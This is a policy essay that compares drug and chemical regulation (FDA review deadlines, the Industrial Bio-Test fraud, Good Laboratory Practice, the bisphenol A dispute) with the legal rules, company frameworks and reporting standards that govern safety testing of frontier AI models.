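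A realist can still accept much of Jasanoff's account, including every row of her table. She writes that one need not be a strict constructivist to see that regulatory science is especially open to conflicting interpretations. But she and a realist would judge a regulatory process differently. Jasanoff thinks that negotiation among experts, officials and interested groups works better than courtroom-style argument, largely because it produces conclusions that people accept. One of her successes is an FDA panel on sulphites, food preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal reactions. She judges it a success because the partial ban that followed met no serious opposition, while a realist would also want to know whether fewer people with asthma fell ill.

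## Who requires the evidence and how much time there is

The diabetes drug Avandia reached the American market in 1999 because it lowered patients' blood sugar. Eight years later, an analysis of 42 studies found that it raised the risk of death from heart attacks and other cardiovascular problems, which kill most people with diabetes. Glaxo, the manufacturer, disputed the analysis. Politicians and reporters asked how the FDA had let this happen. *Fast Track* (Messner, 2008), a history of American drug regulation since the 1960s, gives part of the answer. The agency had accepted blood-sugar readings, which a company can collect in a fairly small and short trial, without requiring evidence that patients had fewer blood-sugar crises or hospital stays.

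Companies have little reason to go beyond the required studies, so an agency that accepts blood-sugar readings will get trials that measure blood sugar. The law also determines which question the studies must answer. The FDA needs to know whether a drug is safe and effective, so a company that discovers something interesting about how the drug works still has to answer that question. The law or the agency sets a deadline, and Jasanoff listed deadlines among the main differences between regulatory science and university research.

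The right date for a decision is hard to choose. In the spring of the Avandia scandal, the FDA was also deciding whether to approve Provenge, a new treatment for prostate cancer. Its advisers had voted 13 to 4 for approval, although the evidence that the drug extended survival, by a median of 4.5 months at best, came mainly from one small trial. Two of the advisers who doubted the result persuaded the agency to ask for more data. Patients rallied on Capitol Hill, the manufacturer's share price collapsed, and both advisers received threats.

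Critics attacked the FDA in the same few months for approving one drug too easily and for delaying another. Messner argues that these complaints are connected. The smaller trials and laboratory measurements criticised in Avandia's case came out of decades of reform, which responded to earlier complaints that the agency was slow and overcautious.

### What happens near a deadline

In 1992 the FDA gained the power to charge drug companies substantial fees, and in exchange it agreed to review their applications faster. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law obliged it to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But company fees paid for about half of the $680 million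 it would spend on new-drug reviews that year, so it had a good reason to meet them.

In March 2008, Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

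The FDA said the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five black box warnings, but he said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. He put his raw data online and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarised them that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

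The correction cut the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold. The percentages also represent few drugs, about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second, so four or five missing warnings could change the result a good deal, and the exact ratio is not very reliable.

The deadlines may also not have caused the problems. If reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the last week, the drugs approved last will be riskier even if nobody hurried. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, economists at the FDA, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis ignored obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result, and that the data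 still contained clear errors.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at a different kind of deadline. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. The drugs approved then are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. A difficult application might well take until its own deadline, but there is less reason for it to finish just before Christmas. Cohen and colleagues think officials rush to meet internal targets. Regulators could still be leaving their hardest files until the end of the year, but the finding makes hurry a more likely explanation than it was in 2008.

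It also suggests that a deadline can affect a decision even if no law sets it. An AI developer with a launch date could come under the same pressure, and its position is worse in one respect, because it can release the model when testers run out of time unless its own rules or the law prevent it. If an FDA reviewer runs out of time, the agency can still ask for more data, and the drug stays off the market while the company collects it.

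### What the law requires of AI developers

As of December 2026, the law prevents very little. Under the European Union's AI Act, some general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Companies must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and can ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, unlike a pesticide manufacturer, which needs the EPA's approval before selling a product.

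In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the three laws as versions of one template.

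The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how much the template leaves to the developer. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, tests models against them and uses the results in release decisions, but the Act does not name any test or score.

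Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may use no outside evaluators as long as it reports that. A system card that contains the required information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, the developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

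The Act's definition of catastrophic risk influences what testers should measure. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. OpenAI's framework concerns harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A threshold designed for disasters of that size could miss a model that helps someone kill 200 people, so OpenAI will have to show that its tests also cover smaller events, or add tests that do.

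The Illinois definition also excludes harm from information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the question includes how a model compares with existing sources. A virology test scored against human experts does not show how much of a model's knowledge a determined person could have found in a library. To find out, testers would need to compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet and some time.

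Illinois added an annual audit to the template. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the Act, including the developer's own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has "substantially complied", and the company publishes a redacted copy of the report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no comparable audit requirement. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

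| | Who tests the model | Who checks the developer | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can also run evaluations | The AI Office | None in advance; the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The state, through fines | None in advance |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The state | None in advance |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | An outside auditor from 2028, and the attorney general | None in advance |

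While Illinois legislators were considering the bill, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the audit would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certification. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

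Didech addressed whether auditors exist, but TechNet had asked what they would measure against. An Illinois auditor has to decide only whether a company did what the Act and the company's own framework require, not whether a model is safe. Accountants regularly do similar work. But if the framework commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate. TechNet's worry is therefore partly justified, although developers could remove much of the problem by writing more precise frameworks.

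Large developers have also made a promise to the federal government. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Whether the state laws will last

The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither move was a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

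Congress does have that power. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the Illinois Act. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stand. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

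This uncertainty affects research as well as legal work. An EPA applicant can look up which studies the agency expects and begin a long one with some confidence that it will be needed. A laboratory considering two years of work on a better test of biological risk cannot yet tell which government, if any, would ask for the result. It would be safer to develop a test that AI developers already want, and they mostly want tests that fit their own frameworks.

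### Frameworks as laws that companies write for themselves

For AI evaluations, the document that most resembles a legal demand is usually the developer's own safety framework. The state laws give the framework some legal force, but the developer still writes it.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and several thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that the companies did not define measurably. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development.

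SaferAI had helped write the benchmark it used, and it compared a very young industry with old ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also scored companies' written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A better comparison is with what other AI companies had already written. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

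State laws may make the vagueness worse. Suppose two developers in Illinois give their models the same test of hacking ability. The first has promised to delay release if the score passes 60%, and the second has promised to consider appropriate measures. Both models score 65%, and both companies release them. The first company has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second has probably complied. A lawyer advising either company would recommend the second wording. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a first violation by a company just above the $500 million threshold, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

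A company can also change its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the rewritten policy dropped that commitment. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

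The argument for the change is reasonable. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may get the same dangerous abilities a few months later from companies that take less care. A company may also be more honest if it drops a promise it no longer expects to keep. But the change limits what an evaluation can decide. Under the earlier policy, a test result and the state of the safeguards determined whether Anthropic should pause. Under the new one, the same result may or may not lead to a pause, depending on how well a competitor is doing, which a tester cannot measure. If every company waits for a significant lead before it pauses, and no company has one, none will pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies that judged risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

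Regulators revise their rules too. Messner treats the FDA's rules as resources that officials keep reinterpreting, and she found that making a rule was often closely connected with breaking one. Some of the changes that people think of as responses to AIDS in the 1980s had been circulating since the 1960s and 1970s. So changing a framework is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Regulators differ from AI developers in who can object to the change. A House committee called a hearing on the FDA's handling of Avandia within weeks of the news, and the agency had to answer. Anthropic could rewrite its policy without asking anyone. In Illinois, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework will have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the Act gives nobody the job of rejecting a bad justification.

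### Tests and models at different speeds

Toxicologists need about two years to find out whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, because that is roughly a laboratory rat's lifetime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months later, in November. If OpenAI kept up that pace, it would release about eight more versions during a two-year study that began on the day GPT-6 Astra came out.

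A slow study of a chemical is still worth doing because the chemical does not change. The captan farmers spray today is the same molecule the Canadian panel argued about in 1981, so a good study from that time still applies. A result about Astra applies to Astra and perhaps to successors that resemble it closely enough, but nobody has a reliable way to judge how close they must be. OpenAI could reasonably skip the Critical biology tests on the weaker GPT-6 Luna, but it cannot use that shortcut when a new model is stronger than the last.

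The Illinois Act has the same difficulty. Developers must publish a new transparency report when they substantially modify a model, but each large developer's framework describes how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that improves a model a little every fortnight might never have to report, even if the total change over a year is large. Annual audits will not solve this, because auditors will check whether the company followed its framework and will not retest each version.

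Outside testers have had even less time than developers. Anyone outside OpenAI who tested Astra after the 7 August announcement had less than four weeks before the release. The UK AI Security Institute did not finish the tests in which Astra acts over many steps.

Those were probably the worst tests to lose. A question-and-answer test takes minutes, and a tester can run thousands of questions at once. A test of whether a model can break into a protected system takes as long as the break-in does, and Astra's attack on the browser took 41 hours in all. Experts had to supervise the attack, and someone had to read the record afterwards. As models work on longer tasks, the tests that resemble real danger will take longer, and fewer of them will fit in a fixed window before release.

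The states' timetables suit a slower technology. Illinois signed its law in 2026 and will begin audits in 2028. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, opposed a federal proposal to override state AI laws for three years because it would stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But a state that takes a year to pass a law and another to start enforcing it will also be late.

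One response would be to shorten the tests, but the tests that are easiest to shorten show least about what a model can do over days of work. Another would be to continue testing after release, as the EPA already does with some pesticides. A developer could release a model to a limited group, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, while outsiders finish the slow tests, and widen access only when the results arrive. This would give testers more time without making every customer wait. It would work only if somebody could delay the wider release when the results were late, and under present laws that person would work for the developer.

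## Test protocols and laboratory quality

An official who receives a report on a two-year rat study has no time to repeat the study before making a decision, and can only judge from the report how far to believe it. Until the late 1970s, American regulators mostly assumed that a laboratory had done what its report described.

### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Industrial Bio-Test, owned by the Nalco Chemical Company, was one of the largest private testing laboratories in the United States. Its false data led Canada to re-examine captan and other pesticides, which is how Salter came to sit on the captan panel. A federal investigation into careless work at several private laboratories grew into a criminal case against Industrial Bio-Test. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests the laboratory had run. The fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved for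 use in the United States. In 1983 a court found three of the laboratory's men guilty of doctoring data and sentenced them to prison.

This account comes from *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008), which criticises the rules the government wrote in response to the fraud. They think the fraud was possible because other scientists rarely reviewed contract laboratories' results and hardly ever tried to repeat them.

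The FDA issued its rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in 1978, and the EPA followed in 1983. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a version that applies in all its member countries.

### What Good Laboratory Practice covers

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) governs how a laboratory runs and records a study. The laboratory must write a study plan and follow it. It needs trained staff, calibrated equipment and written procedures for routine tasks, and it must check the identity, purity and concentration of the chemical it gives the animals. Quality-assurance staff review the work, government inspectors can visit, and the laboratory keeps the raw data.

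Suppose a laboratory reports that rat 214 weighed 310 grams in week 40. An inspector can ask for the original entry, find out who weighed the rat and whether they were trained to do so, and check when the scales were last calibrated. A laboratory that invented the rat would also have to invent these records and keep them consistent with the records of feed, cages and doses. A determined laboratory could still do this, but it would take much more work.

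Inspectors checking compliance with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) do not assess whether a rat was the right animal to use. Myers and colleagues point out that GLP sets no standard for the quality of the research design or the sensitivity of the measurements, and that a laboratory can comply with it while using outdated methods. Separate test guidelines cover some of this. A guideline for a reproduction study, for example, specifies how many generations of animals to breed and which organs to examine. Both defenders and critics of GLP tend to confuse it with these guidelines. Defenders credit GLP with making laboratories use enough animals, although that requirement comes mainly from the guidelines, and critics blame it for old-fashioned measurements that the guidelines prescribe.

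A new measurement takes a long time to get into a guideline. Rochelle Tyl, a toxicologist who ran some of the most disputed studies of recent decades, describes the process in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009), her reply to Myers and colleagues. Experts from government, universities and industry consider the proposal. For a new kind of study, several laboratories try the method on chemicals whose effects are known, some under code names. The agency then publishes the results with a draft guideline and invites comments. The process does admit new ideas, since nearly all the new measurements in current guidelines began in university research. It also gives officials good reason to expect similar results from different laboratories.

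GLP therefore helps with only one of the questions that an official might ask about a study.

| Question about a study | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Did the laboratory do what its report describes? | GLP records, audits and inspections |
| Did it use an accepted method? | The test guideline |
| Could the method have detected the harm? | Validation trials, or a check within the study itself |
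| Would another laboratory get the same result? | Independent replication |

### The dispute over bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard, clear plastics and in the resins that line food cans. It acts like a weak form of the hormone oestrogen, and most people take in a little with their food, probably less than half a microgram per kilogram of body weight a day. Hundreds of university and government studies reported that low doses had effects in animals, including on the prostate, mammary glands and brain. A few industry-funded GLP studies found no such effects. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2006 and the FDA in a 2008 draft relied mainly on the GLP studies and judged BPA safe at the levels people encounter. Both agencies had said they would use all available data, but according to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human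 Exposure*, they left out nearly 1,000 studies that did not meet the GLP criterion.

Myers and 35 co-authors objected. One of them was Frederick vom Saal, whose own mouse experiments were part of the dispute. Their best argument concerned positive controls. A positive control is a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect being studied, to check that the experiment can detect it. In two of the GLP studies, the positive-control mice received a small dose of DES, a synthetic oestrogen, and it had no effect on them. A federal expert panel decided that both experiments were unusable.

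Tyl answered that vom Saal himself had recommended that dose of DES, and that nobody had replicated his finding that such a low oral dose affects the prostate. If she is right, the laboratories did nothing wrong. But the experiments still lacked a working positive control, so it is hard to know whether they could have detected an effect of BPA.

The agencies gave most weight to a newer mouse study directed by Tyl. She fed one group of mice estradiol, a natural oestrogen, at roughly 100 micrograms per kilogram a day, and it had the expected effects. Myers and colleagues thought this dose was far too high to prove much. In many experiments BPA needs about 1,000 times the dose of a strong oestrogen to have the same effect, so mice that respond only to 100 micrograms of estradiol would not respond to less than about 100 milligrams of BPA. Tyl replied that her mice had shown some effects at a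 tenth of that estradiol dose, and that none of the critics' examples involved estradiol taken by mouth. But by the critics' ratio, even mice that respond to the lower dose would need about 10 milligrams of BPA, some 20,000 times what people take in. Her study was therefore weak evidence about doses like those in food, at least for effects that BPA produces in the same way as ordinary oestrogen.

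She also had an argument that did not depend on the sensitivity of her mice. The gut and liver convert more than 95% of swallowed BPA into an inactive form before it enters the general circulation. Many of the experiments that found effects had injected BPA or implanted it under the skin, which avoids this step.

The two sides also argued about the size of the mice's prostates. In Tyl's untreated mice they weighed more than 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, and the critics suspected that her staff had weighed surrounding tissue as well. Tyl said that prostates grow with age and that hers were within the published range. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, pointed out that her article gave the animals' age as about 14 weeks, while she had told one hearing that they were six months old and another that they were five. According to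 them, she confirmed that the article was inaccurate. GLP can help settle this sort of question, because the archive should show when every animal was born and died, but it can't help decide whether a mouse that needs so much estradiol is the right one for the experiment.

Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), officials of five trade associations representing the chemical, pesticide, oil, soap and food industries, defended the agencies in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*. They argued that a journal's referees read a summary of an experiment and almost never see the laboratory's records, whereas an agency that receives a GLP study can audit the raw data, recalculate the results and reach its own conclusion. They agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion, and in a later letter, *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010), they denied wanting to exclude academic studies in advance.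 Myers and colleagues wanted to keep GLP for industry studies.

A GLP study deserves extra weight in one respect, because an official can be more confident that the reported numbers are the ones the laboratory measured. That matters a good deal after the fraud at Industrial Bio-Test. But GLP gives no extra confidence that the experiment could have detected the harm, which is mostly what the BPA dispute was about.

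### The joint study

In 2010 the FDA and two other federal research bodies set up the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA) to bring academic and regulatory studies together. *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* says that the continuing argument was sending the public conflicting messages. An FDA laboratory ran the core study, which followed GLP and lasted two years, in rats. It also supplied animals and tissues to university researchers, who looked for effects the guidelines do not cover. According to *Consortium-Based Science*, the university groups helped to set the protocol. They did not know which animals had received BPA, because a federal office kept the codes until the work was done.

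Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025), in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, describe the design of the core study. Rats received one of five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day, or one of two doses of the oestrogen used in contraceptive pills, or neither. Some stopped receiving their dose at weaning and others continued for life. This design met several of the earlier objections because it included a positive control and both camps worked on the same animals, so feed or housing could not explain differences between their results.

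The positive control worked, since the higher oestrogen dose had clear effects on the females. At BPA doses below 25,000 micrograms, there were scattered differences between treated and untreated rats, but these did not grow with the dose or recur across organs and ages. According to the report, BPA might have caused some of the changes seen at the highest dose, in the female reproductive organs and the male pituitary gland.

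Each side found support for its earlier view. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* stresses that even the lowest dose affected the brain, prostate, heart and other organs, in both the core study and the academic ones. Badding and her co-authors, who work for a consulting firm and for Covestro, a BPA manufacturer, argue that even the highest dose did no harm. In one comparison, rats on the highest dose had ovaries averaging 136 milligrams, against 157 in their untreated group. But the untreated rats in the other arm of the study averaged 140, so Badding's team suspects that the 157 was a fluke.

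The two sides disagree about what a real effect looks like. Toxicologists normally expect more of a chemical to do more harm. If that holds for BPA, a difference that appears at 2.5 micrograms and vanishes at 250 is probably chance, especially in a study that makes hundreds of comparisons. Researchers who study hormones say low and high doses can have opposite effects, as some have reported for oestrogen and the prostate, so they find a difference at the lowest dose alone quite plausible. No protocol could settle this, because the disagreement is about how to read the results.

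In 2023 EFSA lowered its tolerable daily intake for BPA to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, 20,000 times less than the temporary limit it had set in 2015. Its *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* took the CLARITY-BPA data into account, but it based the new limit on a mouse study of a type of immune cell that CLARITY-BPA had not measured. The German Research Foundation's food safety commission objected in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* that nobody knows how an increase in those cells affects health, or whether it occurs in people. It also noted that regulators had proposed five limits for BPA since 2006, the highest 250,000 times the lowest.

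The programme narrowed the argument, since nobody now needs to ask about basic laboratory errors such as giving rats the wrong feed. But regulators who agree on a study's quality can still set very different limits.

### What a report on an AI test should contain

AI evaluation has no equivalent of GLP. The nearest thing to a shared protocol is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on question-and-answer tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. A reviewer gives each of its 28 criteria one point, half a point or nothing, based only on the company's own report.

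| Part | Criteria | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat the test concerns; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed; for a grading model, which model, its instructions and how it compared with people |
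| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested; which safeguards were active and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and other help the model had |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | For a human comparison, who took part, how they scored, and their time, tools and pay; otherwise, why there is none and what replaces it |
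| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what results would have changed it; predictions for the near future; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

The criteria on threat relevance require a developer to specify the danger. One example answer describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Low and high scores may also differ in strength as evidence. In another example answer, novices average 60% on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that scores above it may only be good at multiple-choice questions. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer set the threshold before running the test.

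The nine criteria on construction and grading matter most when answers are long, because someone has to judge whether a model's description of an experiment would work, and experts may disagree. A report earns half a point for stating that its human graders mostly agreed, and full credit for giving a statistic. If another AI model grades the answers, the developer should compare its marks with human experts' marks, because some grading models favour answers from their own family of models. The developer must also mention any changes to somebody else's test. OpenAI once turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one, which made it harder and more realistic but also changed what a score meant.

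Elicitation has the closest connection with the BPA dispute. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, like a rat study that finds no effect, can mean either that the danger is absent or that the test could not detect it. The model may have refused to answer, or a software tool may have failed. The performance criteria call for results under other conditions, which help to expose such problems. In the criteria's invented example, a model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with extra software, more time and the best of five attempts. Human experts in the example average 62%, so the model is either well below them or slightly above them, depending on how hard the testers tried.

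STREAM has no criterion for a positive control in the toxicologist's sense, and it would benefit from one. Testers could run the same set-up on a model known to have the ability, or include a few tasks that any capable model should solve. If either check fails, the set-up is at fault.

The baseline criteria also take into account the opposite mistake, in which a model looks more dangerous than it is because the people it is compared with were badly paid or short of time and scored poorly. A developer with no human comparison can compare the model with earlier ones or use expert opinion, as OpenAI did when it surveyed 14 experts about the SHP2 test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparison with earlier models has a ratcheting effect, because each new model may be only slightly better than the last even as the models become dangerous.

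The interpretation criteria go beyond Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). A developer should state what evidence would have led it to the opposite conclusion, preferably in a document submitted to an outside body before testing. It should also predict how much better users will do with the model over the next three to six months as they find new ways to use it. And it should disclose how long its staff had to think about the results, since some companies have allowed only a few days.

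These are sensible demands, and many would take a developer only a few sentences to meet. But STREAM states plainly that it covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could get full marks by describing a useless evaluation perfectly, or by lying. If a company withholds dangerous details, an outside body such as a government AI institute can see them and vouch for them in the report. Apart from that, nobody inspects the records, so STREAM is closer to the reporting checklists of medical journals than to the rules that followed Industrial Bio-Test.

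### A proposal to make safety claims reproducible

In May 2026 Vishwarupe, Flechais and two other computer scientists at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, should demand more evidence for claims that a powerful model is safe. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the most important claims are often the hardest to check. Anyone can rerun an ordinary image-recognition experiment, but the claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may rest on a paragraph of prose. The paper cites a 2025 transparency index in which companies averaged 40 points out of 100. No major developer had adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, the problem that made Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench doubtful.

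Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim in their paper and give the evidence that a reader needs to assess it. They would then choose one of three levels of disclosure:

- **Public.** The authors release the questions, code, grading rules and model version, and the claim carries full weight.
- **Controlled.** The material is too dangerous to publish, so a confidential panel examines it and issues a public statement. The claim carries slightly less weight.
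- **Restricted.** Nobody outside can see the material. The authors may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

The rule for restricted evidence is the best part of the proposal. It allows justified secrecy, but stops authors from drawing the same conclusion from secret evidence as from evidence that others have checked.

Five new questions on the conference's checklist would put this into effect. Authors would say whether they make such a claim, which level applies and why, whether they have supplied the prompts and grading rules, exactly which version of the system they tested and in what setting, and how uncertain their numbers are. The conference would add these questions in the first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven university researchers and government specialists would start work, taking at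 most five papers a year. Public labels and penalties would begin in the third year. The conference could reject a paper without review if its authors claimed the controlled level in bad faith.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer several objections, including the danger of leaks and the risk that the small pool of qualified reviewers will be too close to the companies. It is harder to answer the objection that AI companies do not need a conference's approval and mostly publish the claims that justify releases in system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their important research to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy, which is true of new training methods. But OpenAI released Astra on the strength of its own system card, and the proposed rule would not have applied. The rule would have more effect if a body that already receives such documents adopted it,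 for instance the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

Outsiders who rerun a flawed test with the same questions will get the same flawed score, so reproducibility alone does not show that a test is sound. Rerunning a test still helps indirectly, because outsiders who have the questions can notice that some of them are wrong.

### Errors in the tests

Two recent audits suggest that many benchmark problems may be faulty. SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can change real software so that it passes certain checks, and OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (2026) published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

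Suppose that 30% of the tasks in a test reject every correct answer. A model that doesn't cheat can then score at most 70%, and one that scores 60% has solved about 86% of the working tasks. If the company's threshold for concern is 65%, the model falls below it only because of the faulty tasks. Other faults raise scores, for example when loose checks accept wrong answers. A tester who knows only the share of faulty tasks cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

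Neither of these is a test of dangerous abilities, and there is some reason to expect such tests to be worse. Programmers and mathematicians all over the world study SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath results, and a mathematician can often prove that an answer is wrong. Few people can see the questions in a private test of weapons knowledge, and experts may disagree about the answers. McCaslin and colleagues note that models' scores on several public biology tests stopped rising well below 100%, probably in part because some of the official answers were wrong.

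A GLP-style audit would not have found these errors, because the testers could have kept perfect records, used the right version of the model, followed the study plan and still produced wrong scores. Someone also has to check the questions, as laboratories check a new toxicology method by trying it on chemicals they already understand. Publishing the questions would let more people check them, but the questions could then end up in the next model's training data. A confidential panel like the one proposed for NeurIPS could check a private test without making it public, if it had enough time and the right experts.

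### Whether to fix standards now

Some people want AI evaluation standards as soon as possible, and others worry that an early standard will preserve bad tests. The main argument for speed is that standards would make reporting more honest. Without one, a developer can choose the scoring method after seeing the scores, or report only the version with all its safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues cite worse conduct in other industries, where Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Most AI developers are probably not planning anything similar, but staff who test a model under commercial pressure also make mistakes, and a clear list of requirements would help them.

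The other side can point to BPA, where Tyl's study measured organ weights and other visible changes by methods that Myers and colleagues say were established by the 1950s. In 1996 Congress ordered the EPA to develop better tests for chemicals that interfere with hormones. The agency was supposed to have them ready by 2000 but announced its proposed set only in 2009, and Myers and colleagues called it "woefully inadequate". Once a test is in a guideline, companies have laboratories equipped to run it and officials have decades of results to compare, so it is hard to replace even with a better one. An AI test could become entrenched in the same way, and it would go out of date much sooner.

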